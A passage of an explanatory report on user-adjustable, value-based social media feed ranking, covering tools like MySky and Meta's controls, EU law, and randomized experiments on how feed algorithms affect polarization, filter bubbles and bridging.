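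By default, engagement and constructiveness have equal weights. If each score runs from 0 to 1 and the system adds the weighted scores, an insult that scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. A careful objection that scores 0.5 for engagement and 0.6 for constructiveness gets 0.55 and ranks higher. If the user changes the weights to 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, the insult gets 0.68 and the objection gets 0.52, so the insult ranks higher. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows how each part of the ranking contributed to a post's position. The participants in Goyal and colleagues' study would probably have welcomed this panel, at least when something looked wrong.

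Analysing posts makes MySky more expensive than a feed that relies on likes. According to AT Protocol, running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month because it has to process every post on the network as it appears. A feed that scored every post for 19 values would cost a similar amount. Other developers can use MySky's system instead of each paying for their own.

### What Meta lets people change

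Meta calls its main control Your Algorithm. Facebook builds a list of topics from what a person does in the app, and the person can add or remove entries (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). An added topic gets extra weight for a limited time. After that, how much of it the person sees presumably depends on their behaviour. Someone who adds local history but keeps watching celebrity gossip may eventually see as little local history as before.

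In October 2026, Facebook added a chatbot prompt that lets people make requests in plain language, in the main feed and in Reels, its short-video section. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the system responds to changes immediately. After people tap "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. This could fix the buttons' worst fault if people answer.

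Instagram's version reached the main feed in June 2026. It does not let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month, Instagram tested more features that still left out some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*.

### Topics or values?

The controls differ in what they ask of the user and in what they leave the software to guess.

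| Control | Effort | What the software has to guess | Can it express a value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | One tap | Why the user disliked the post | No |
| Topic list on Facebook or Instagram | A few taps | Which posts on the topic the user wants | No |
| Keyword filter | Trial and error | Nothing, but it misses posts that use other words | Hardly |
| Custom feed by someone else | Finding it | Depends on the maker | If the maker builds it in |
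| MySky | A few sliders | Whether a post is constructive | One, which its makers defined |
| Written request | A few sentences, then corrections | What the user means | Possibly |
| Interview | Several questions | Less, because it can ask | Possibly |

None of the large platforms' controls described here lets users choose values directly. MySky comes closest among the feeds that many people use, but its "constructive" setting combines several of Schwartz's values with a style of argument. A user can turn it up or down but can't ask for more caring or less dominance. Stray's team plans to add a language model that scores posts against the user's own description of what they want to see, which would allow such requests.

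Bonsai users can already ask for values such as caring, because GPT-4o compares every post with the user's words. Someone could ask for posts in which people look after one another. On Facebook, the same request might lead to posts about acts of kindness, or the system might turn it into a topic such as volunteering. Auditors could check which happens by entering the request in one of two otherwise identical accounts and scoring both feeds for caring.

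Written requests can also include exceptions and matters of taste that Schwartz's list leaves out. But they are harder to compare across people, and they don't show how much of one value a person would give up for another.

So far, people have mostly asked for topics. More than half of the feeds in the Bonsai study combined two or more topics, and the rest focused on a single topic or hobby. Some people also asked for feeds without outrage or rude posts, which is closer to asking for a value. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* suggests that people focus on topics because they imagine new feeds in terms of the ones they know. Platforms that offer only lists of topics may therefore have led their users to want only topics.

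### Who wants control, and who uses it

In a YouGov poll from September 2026, 46% of people preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Heavy users leaned toward the algorithmic feed. They may use social media a lot because the algorithm suits them, or they may have grown used to it. Their answers fit the platforms' own experiments, in which people with chronological feeds came back less often. Some of the 46% may have been rejecting only engagement ranking, and might have chosen a feed like MySky if the pollsters had described one.

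Far fewer people go looking for an alternative. Of the 88,302 Bluesky feeds that Zhou and colleagues examined, 39,233 had no likes at all, and the median among the rest was three. Likes are the best public sign of a feed's following. The total was about 1.3 million, so even if each like came from a different person, no more than 4% of the 33 million accounts in the data had liked a custom feed. (Some people use feeds without liking them, and many accounts are probably dormant.)

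Feed makers blamed Bluesky for part of this. They said new users didn't know custom feeds existed, and one complained that the list of suggested feeds had hardly changed in two years. A participant in Goyal and colleagues' first study had never looked through Bluesky's options because the options felt "more invisible".

MySky has reached a much larger audience. Stray (2026) reports in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that over 60,000 people use it each day, roughly 6% of Bluesky's daily users. But that figure doesn't show how many have ever moved a slider. If most haven't, the makers' default of counting engagement and constructiveness equally affects more people than the controls do.

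Greenwood and Garg's feed of academic papers needs no setup, but about half of the people who tried it hardly returned after the first week. Among the rest, use had fallen only slightly after 16 weeks. Custom feeds may always attract a small group that finds them very useful and a larger one that drifts back to the default.

People also expect to use detailed settings infrequently. Of the ten people who compared Goyal and colleagues' controls, five said that managing a feed defeated the purpose of opening one, and one said they would just go to Reddit instead. Seven expected to tap buttons all the time but to open the detailed settings only every week or two. One thought they would open the settings mainly to reverse unwanted effects of their own taps. Since they made these predictions after a single session, they may well open the settings less often in practice.

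According to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm in December 2026, as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms. This will be a larger test of whether people use such controls. How many teenagers opt out will probably depend on how easy the setting is to find and whether they can still easily see their friends' posts afterwards.

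### A right to switch ranking off

The law has so far done more to let people opt out of a ranking than to let them change it. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. It does not require platforms to offer more than one option, but if they do, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself.

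Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services, such as X and Meta's platforms, to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A newest-first feed of followed accounts is an obvious way to comply. It is less clear whether ranking a feed by weights the user typed in would count as profiling, since the software would use personal preferences without having to infer them.

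Both articles allow platforms to keep their engagement feeds as the default. In 2026, Australia moved towards making chronological feeds the default. That would affect people who never open their settings, probably the majority, but it would not give them more ways to rank a feed.

Someone who wants more posts about caring may gain little from switching off the algorithm and seeing posts in chronological order. If she follows 50 friends who each post once a day and a news outlet that posts 50 times a day, half of her feed will come from the outlet. She can unfollow the outlet and miss its news, or go back to the feed ranked by engagement. If she had the right to set the ranking, she could keep following the outlet but see less of it, and move her friends' kinder posts to the top.

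Such a right would be harder to enforce than a right to a chronological feed, which a regulator can check by looking at the times of the posts. To check that a slider for caring works, the regulator needs a definition of caring, a classifier whose mistakes it understands, and access to all the posts the feed could have shown, since a feed may contain little caring because few of those posts expressed it.

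Lawmakers could avoid prescribing the sliders by requiring platforms to let outside software rank posts. Users could then switch providers if a feed didn't work as promised, though the providers would need access to posts and some information about their users. Bluesky gives outsiders this access by choice, but neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires X or Meta to do the same.

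## What happens to people when their feed is ranked differently?

A right to change how a feed is ranked matters more if the ranking affects the people who read it. To test whether it does, researchers assign people to feeds at random and survey them afterwards. Surveying people who already use different feeds isn't enough, because people with different opinions may have picked different feeds in the first place. Nearly all of these experiments took place in the United States. Most measured political opinions or affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

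### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments that each changed one feature of the feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users newest-first feeds. These users spent less time on Meta's platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarization over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They detected no change in users' attitudes.

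Two other changes to the feed had no detectable effect on political opinions. Princeton SPIA (2023) describes an experiment that removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements for six weeks.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) reports a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, Facebook ranked all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning lower in the feed. Such posts then made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources rather than from the other side. None of the eight attitudes measured, including affective polarization,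 changed detectably.

This result rules out large effects but not small ones. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If people rated the other party from 0 to 100 and their answers had a standard deviation of 25, that would exclude a change of three points but not a change of one or two. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, so the control groups in these experiments did not see Facebook's usual feed.

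### Turning X's algorithm on

The 2020 experiment with newest-first feeds removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years. If an algorithm has lasting effects, removing it may change nothing even if adding it did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both adding and removing the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to either the For You feed or the Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey. At the start, 76% of them were using For You and 24% Following, so the random assignment made some people switch in each direction.

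The table shows how the people who switched differed from those who began on the same feed and stayed on it, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
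| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Gauthier and colleagues found that only the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant. Turning it on moved people's answers to the policy and current events questions, taken together, 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

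The researchers attribute the difference to what the algorithm showed people and whom they then followed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the For You feed and 14.6% of the Following feed. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the For You feed and 21.5% in the Following feed, while news organizations supplied 11.3% and 26.7%. People who were new to the algorithm began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them, who then appeared in their Following feeds too. By the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts made up about 24% of these people's Following feeds, compared with 15% for those who had never switched.

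The For You algorithm can still affect what people see after they turn it off, because it influenced whom they follow. Suppose a man has used the For You feed for three years and has followed a dozen activists he first saw there. If he switches to the Following feed, he stops seeing posts from accounts he doesn't follow but still sees the activists. He would also still be following them if he installed an extension that ranked posts by caring or tolerance.

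This explanation is plausible but not proven. Gauthier and colleagues did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. They infer that its effects last because people who left the For You feed kept following the same kinds of accounts. People who had chosen the Following feed before the study may also react differently to political posts. They were a little older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

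The estimates are also imprecise, because only about 1,200 people started on the Following feed. The 95% confidence interval for the overall shift in opinion runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the true effect could be a third of the reported effect. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Gauthier and colleagues had to test X's algorithm as it was, but Bluesky lets outsiders supply feeds, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) wrote their own algorithms for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest first. The third, which the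 researchers call "diversified", moved down posts from people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed showed people more political posts and more moral outrage than the chronological feed did. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) puts the largest increases at about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, but this mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as intended. In the reviews published with Brady's article, a referee commenting on the original plan similarly called this outcome "almost like a manipulation check".

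The effects on people's impressions of one another are more informative. Those with the engagement feed came to think that there was more hostility between the parties. They also misjudged how other people felt about toxic posts, in a direction that the researchers had not expected. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought others were less tolerant of such posts than they really were. Brady suggests that they had seen a lot of people objecting. (A quotation in the university's press release describes the opposite mistake, but the release also calls the result unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's version better.)

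People with the engagement feed did not post, like or share differently from the others. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer. Hardly anyone in Brady's experiment engaged with toxic posts, which left little room for a change.

After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady takes this as evidence that a calmer feed need not bore people into leaving. But Brady and colleagues required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the study could not show whether people would otherwise have stopped using Bluesky.

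Three groups of fewer than 700 people are also small for this kind of research. Another referee, commenting on an early plan for 1,600 participants, warned that algorithms usually change attitudes by much less than the 0.10 standard deviations the design could detect. Surveying people every week helps, but the experiment could still have missed a small change in how people felt about the other party.

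### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments on X and Bluesky changed many things about a feed at once. A more precise method is to pick one social value, score every post for it and re-rank the feed by the score, much as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did with Schwartz's values. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) applied this method to democratic attitudes. They took eight attitudes that political scientists consider harmful to democracy, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines, and turned the definition of each attitude into instructions for scoring posts.

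In the first study, 1,380 Americans each saw a version of a prepared feed of political posts. People whose version placed the antidemocratic posts near the bottom felt 0.25 standard deviations less hostile toward the other party than people whose version was ranked by engagement. GPT-4 then scored the posts, and its scores correlated with those of human coders at 0.75. A study of 558 more people found the same effect when GPT-4's scores set the order. Participants did not rate the altered feeds as less enjoyable or see the re-ranking as a threat to free speech. But the researchers had prepared the posts, and participants might have reacted differently to changes in their own feeds.

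Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to people's own For You feeds on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension. It only recorded their feeds for the first three days, then re-ranked some participants' feeds for the next seven and left the others unchanged.

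A language model counted how many of the eight antidemocratic attitudes each political post expressed, and the researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of the average feed. In one experiment, the extension moved them far down the feed. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match the reader's politics.

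The table compares each group with its own control group. All the feelings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using X | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |
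| Sadness while using X | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The opposite results in the two experiments are good evidence that hostile posts themselves affect how people feel. The size of the effect is less certain. In the final survey, the confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes with about three years of rising dislike between the parties in the United States. That comparison makes the changes sound bigger than they are, since someone who had rated the other party at 30 out of 100 would now rate it at about 32.

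Adding a few hostile posts changed people's opinion of the other party as much as removing almost all of them, which is odd. The added posts always took the reader's side, while the removed posts could come from either side, and attacks on the other party may do more to lower people's opinion of it. Alternatively, the two effects may differ in size, since neither estimate is precise.

Participants also reported their emotions after the experiment ended, but by then the differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable. Nobody surveyed them again to find out whether the warmth had lasted.

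The researchers found no significant effect on how often people used X, liked posts or reshared them, but this doesn't show that a platform could make its feed calmer without losing engagement. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. A doubling of reshares would matter a great deal to a platform, but in an experiment of this size the difference could be due to chance.

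### Six months of prosocial ranking

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects would appear over a much longer period. Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind MySky, and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms. They selected three entries and added two algorithms of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five to people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, while a control group kept the platforms' ordinary rankings. The final sample had 9,386 people. The algorithms did the following:

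- moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- did the same, but also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identities
- replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal who held a typically conservative view
- replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, an example of "bridging", or favouring posts that people who usually disagree both approve of
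- added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they liked their own party a little less. Their trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points.

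Two of the algorithms had statistically significant effects on their own. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had no clear effect. That may be because reducing hostility matters more, as the results of Piccardi and colleagues suggest. But Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two versions.

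The evidence for even this small effect is moderate. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, and with ten tests at the 5% level, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. They found significant effects on polarization, users' experiences and time spent on the platforms. The estimated effect on polarization was a reduction for all five algorithms, which supports the finding. But the algorithms shared one control group, so an unusual control group could have made all five look good. The algorithms did not measurably affect well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

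People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media with these algorithms, mostly because of the ones that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and the stereotype algorithm removed political posts that they may have wanted. Moving hostile posts down and constructive ones up reduced polarization about as much as adding news did, without a significant effect on people's experiences.

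Changing the ranking had a tiny effect on time spent. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking did not maximize even the time people spent there.

Because the extension worked only on desktop computers, participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects. Stray and colleagues also expect that the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's ranking, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. That is reasonable, but an experiment that changes the feeds of only scattered individuals can't test it.

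### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and year | Length | People | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Three months | 23,377 | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Seven weeks | 4,965 | None detected, though opinions on policy and current events shifted |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | One week | 1,256 | About two points in either direction |
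| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Six months | 9,386 | Gap between the parties 1.5 points smaller |

These findings can both be right, because the effect that Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

Small effects require very large experiments. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

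people needed in each group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Researchers need about 1,100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 18,000 to detect one of 0.03. They can manage with fewer if they survey the same people before and after, as most of these teams did. But a small experiment that finds no effect is only weak evidence that there is none, and if it does find a significant effect, it is likely to have overestimated it.

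The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, so pushing down posts from like-minded friends mainly reduced nonpolitical posts, such as holiday photos and birthday wishes. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose X feeds were at least 5% political, and participants' feeds averaged 32%. They moved only the posts that seemed most likely to cause hostility. Their results may not apply to people who see little politics.

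Results also depend on what researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues think party loyalty and dislike of the other party are harder to change in a few weeks than opinions about a current event. That could explain why turning on X's algorithm shifted views of the war in Ukraine but not affective polarization. Another possible reason is that the algorithm added entertainment as well as activists, so it may not have made feeds much more hostile overall. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm made readers think slightly worse of the other side, but they asked about the tweets readers had just seen, not their lasting views.

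Longer experiments have not found larger effects. Six months of prosocial ranking had no larger effect than one week of moving hostile posts, which suggests that the effects do not keep growing, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. The 2024 experiments took place around a fiercely contested election, and the effects may be weaker in a quieter year.

### A feed that people tune themselves

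In all the re-ranking experiments, the researchers chose what to promote. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) quotes Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the X experiment, as saying it demonstrates a method that "lets researchers and end users have that power". But the participants in that experiment had no such control, and about three quarters of them noticed no effect on their experience of X.

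No long trial has yet shown what happens to people who rank their feeds by their own values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested only whether people could recognise such a feed, and the small study of Bonsai, the Bluesky feed builder, was short and had no control group.

Results from feeds that researchers designed may not apply to feeds that users adjust themselves. Someone who sets the sliders knows what the feed is supposed to do, and may feel better partly because they expect to. Users would also choose different settings, with different effects. One person might turn down dominance and see less hostility, while another might turn up societal security and see more posts about crime.

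The existing experiments also do not show whether a feed can change a person's values. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values before the experiment but not afterwards. If a feed full of posts about achievement makes people care more about achievement, they may turn the achievement slider up further, and their stated values will partly reflect the feed. Anyone who controls a ranking could also use such an effect to persuade people deliberately.

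A user who gets the feed they asked for could still be worse off. For example, someone who asks for more posts about caring can end up seeing more reports from war zones, which might make them more generous, more anxious or both. A trial would have to measure users' mood and behaviour as well as their satisfaction with the feed.

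## Would feeds ranked by values create filter bubbles?

A feed that gives people what they ask for could create a filter bubble, in which they rarely come across anything different and are cut off from people with other preferences. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of value misalignment on X, warned 404 Media of "value echo chambers", in which everything people see agrees with the values they already hold. He called that prospect "very scary and dark". According to Stanford HAI, he also cautioned that a feed re-ranked by its user's stated values might do little more than reflect that person's tastes.

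### Bubbles of values, parties and topics

Most research on filter bubbles measures the range of parties or topics in a feed, but a feed can vary in both and still be narrow in its values. If a user sets tradition to the maximum, her feed might show Ramadan meals, Diwali lamps and Polish folk dances, posted by both Democrats and Republicans, but nobody who thinks people should break with custom. Another user's feed might show only Democrats but have varied values, with posts from a union organiser who prizes loyalty, a company founder who prizes success and a nun who prizes humility.

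| Bubble | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Values | Share of posts expressing the values that the user ranks lowest |
| Party | Share of political posts that come from the other side |
| Topic | Share of posts on the feed's few commonest topics |

Each measure needs a baseline, such as the user's inventory. If 12% of the inventory expresses the grandmother's five lowest values and 4% of her feed does, the ranking has cut the share of those posts by two thirds. A fall to zero would clearly be a bubble and a fall to 11% would not, but nobody has established how large a fall makes a feed a bubble.

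The measure also scores the values expressed in a post, which may differ from the values its author holds. For example, someone who values power may mostly post pictures of their dog. To learn whether a user still sees posts from people with different values, researchers would have to survey the authors in the feed or score everything they post.

### Turning a value down removes its defenders

The classifier that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use could make a filter bubble worse, because it scores an attack on a value as 0. Suppose a user sets tradition to −1 and leaves the other values alone. A post defending arranged marriage that scores 5 for tradition gets a total of −5 and moves down the feed, while a post mocking arranged marriage scores 0 and isn't moved down. The user wanted to see less about tradition, but the feed moves down only the posts that support it.

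Relevance scores like those Borenstein and colleagues used on Reddit would avoid this, because a negative weight would lower the ranking of both posts that defend a value and posts that mock it. Users could still ask to see only the critics, but they wouldn't get such a feed by accident.

### Would people choose to see only their own values?

Epstein suspects that many people want a varied feed, though he told 404 Media that he had no data for this. He also noted that an interest in meeting different people may not be among the 19 values, which means that no slider asks for it directly. (Tolerance comes close, but a feed full of posts praising tolerance could come entirely from people who agree with one another.)

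The re-ranking experiment is mildly reassuring, because people mostly gave more weight to values concerned with other people's welfare. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (about 0.15 in size) between how close two values sit on Schwartz's circle and whether users moved them in the same direction. The correlation should have been much stronger if people had been building feeds around one side of the circle. But averages over 47 people can hide bubbles. If half of them removed tradition and the other half tripled its weight, the average weight would still rise.

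Some people have good reasons to look at content they reject. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users wanted to see false stories so that they could discuss them with relatives who believed them. But ranking tweets by Twitter users' stated preferences removed many posts from the other political side.

Any bubble created by ranking feeds by values should also be compared with the feeds people have now. People on X follow accounts that moderately match their values, and the algorithm then favours posts that match less well, so X already works against a bubble of values. Whether that helps anyone depends on which opposing posts the algorithm picks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter's algorithm raised the share of political tweets from the other side by five percentage points and the share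 from the reader's own side by only two, from 48% to 50%. It also raised the share of political tweets expressing hostility to opponents from 38% to 46%, and readers thought worse of the other side afterwards.

People using a value-ranked feed might see fewer posts from political opponents but understand those opponents better, if the posts that remained were calmer. This is a guess, because no experiment has tested it. Engagement ranking does not reliably broaden a feed either. On Facebook, Guess and colleagues found that it added posts from both sides, but more from the user's own side.

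### How narrow can an ordinary feed become?

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested how far TikTok adapts its feed to a user with strong opinions. They ran 68 fake accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. To give an account an interest, they had it search for a topic, then watch, like and bookmark 25 videos that took one side. After a day's wait, most accounts scrolled through the For You feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days. GPT-4.1 judged each video from its description and audio transcript. These accounts watched and liked videos that took their side, as well as any about cooking, and skipped everything else after a second or two. The cooking videos served as a neutral comparison.

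Eight accounts began with each topic, four on either side. The number of videos they saw on it differed enormously:

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

TikTok created something close to a filter bubble on politics. Political videos soon made up 60–80% of the feed, about 43 a day for each account, and nearly all of them took the account's side. But the feeds did not become more one-sided over time. When the topic was climate change or vaccination, cooking videos gradually took over the feed instead. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because hashtags about vaccines were about as popular as those about politics.

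Another four accounts liked political videos from both sides equally, but their feeds still leaned left. On a scale from 1 (all right-leaning) to −1 (all left-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is the difference between the two shares, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the political ones. The researchers suggest that events in the United States at the time may have contributed.

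Hardly any real people skip every opposing video and bookmark every agreeable one, so the audit shows how narrow a feed can become rather than how narrow most feeds are. It also measured topics and sides, not values. Still, giving 25 likes of one kind instructs a feed much as pushing a slider to the end does, though the person may not realise it. A value slider at least shows users what they have asked for, and they can move it back.

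Counting what a feed contains may also exaggerate how narrow people's reading becomes. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment that compared an algorithm's choices with posts shared by people's contacts. The algorithm showed people less novel material, but they engaged with much more of the novel material it showed, so what they engaged with was more novel overall. A value-ranked feed could have the same effect if its few posts about unfamiliar values were well chosen.

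### Do people start to write like their feeds?

A bubble could become harder to leave if a feed changes its readers as well as suiting them. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such changes in 235 million posts by four million Bluesky users. It covered three opt-in feeds: News, Science and Blacksky, a feed centred on Black users. The researchers compared people who had engaged with a feed with people who never had. They matched them on some 520 traits, such as how often they posted and which words they used, over at least 30 days beforehand.

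The table gives the differences afterwards, in standard deviations. Style covers things like pronouns and function words, and meaning covers what the posts were about.

| Similarity to the feed | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | +0.27 | +0.43 | +0.33 |
| Meaning | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.51 |

These differences are small to moderate. People who had engaged with News or Blacksky also used about 36% more angry words than their matches, but this is only about 0.14 standard deviations, because angry words are rare and their use varies widely between people. People in all three groups wrote "I" less and "they" more, which could reflect us-and-them thinking or just discussion of the news.

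Pal and colleagues conclude that the feeds changed how people write, but people's writing may have changed before they used the feeds. A woman who starts a biology degree will write more about biology and will probably look for a science feed too. Matching her with someone who wrote similarly last month cannot account for the degree. The researchers also had no record of when people first viewed a feed, so they used the first time someone liked, reposted, bookmarked, posted in or otherwise engaged with it. Someone who had just taken up a subject could therefore be counted as "exposed" because of the same change in writing that the researchers attribute to exposure.

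Similar writing doesn't imply similar values either. A priest and an atheist could both pick up the style of the Science feed and still disagree about tradition. To find out whether a value-ranked feed entrenches its user's values, researchers would have to assign such feeds at random and repeat the Portrait Values Questionnaire some months later.

### Keeping every value within a band

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two ways to limit filter bubbles. One is to let users change how common a value is in their feeds only within a percentile range of the whole population. They give no figures, but suppose a tenth of a platform's users see fewer than 2 posts expressing tradition per 100, the typical user sees 8, and a tenth see more than 20. If the platform set the range from the 10th percentile to the 90th, users could choose to see between 2 and 20 such posts per 100.

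| Setting for tradition | Posts per 100 without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| As low as possible | 0 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 8 | 8 |
| Slightly raised | 15 | 15 |
| As high as possible | 60 | 20 |

To apply the cap, the system first ranks the posts by the user's weights and counts those that express tradition. For the user who would get 60, it drops the 40 with the lowest totals and replaces them with the next-best posts that don't express tradition. For the user who would get none, it has to add two, and how it chooses them matters a lot because the two with the highest predicted engagement may be insults. Choosing the two that do best on the user's other values might instead give someone who has turned up caring a post about a family recipe cooked for a sick neighbour.

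The cap would do little to protect rare values. If more than a tenth of users see no posts about humility, the 10th percentile is zero, so humility has no minimum. Even common values can be missing from short feeds, since 2% of a 20-post feed is less than half a post.

The platform also has to decide which feeds to count. If it uses the feeds people would get without the cap, the minimum falls to zero once more than a tenth of users ask for no tradition, which is when a minimum would be most useful. If it uses the feeds people actually get, every feed already lies between 2 and 20, so each new calculation can narrow the band but never widen it. Using X's ordinary For You feeds would avoid both problems, but then the engagement algorithm would determine what counts as a normal amount of tradition.

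### How bridging scores a post

The other remedy is bridging. A bridging algorithm looks at who approves of a post as well as how many people do. X already uses an early version to choose Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. Suppose that 100 liberals and 100 conservatives vote on three posts:

| Post | Liberal upvotes | Conservative upvotes | Total | Smaller number ÷ larger | Product |
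|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.25 | 1,600 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 85 | 0.89 | 1,800 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 25 |

Ranking by total votes puts A first. Multiplying the two numbers puts B first, because a post needs support from both sides to do well. Ranking by balance alone puts C first, although hardly anyone liked it.

For a value-ranked feed, the groups could be people who rank tradition high and people who rank it low. Someone who had lowered the weight on tradition in their feed would then see posts about tradition that others who rank it low had enjoyed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest this kind of approach when they propose looking for posts that conflict with a user's values but that people broadly appreciate.

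### The Copenhagen experiment

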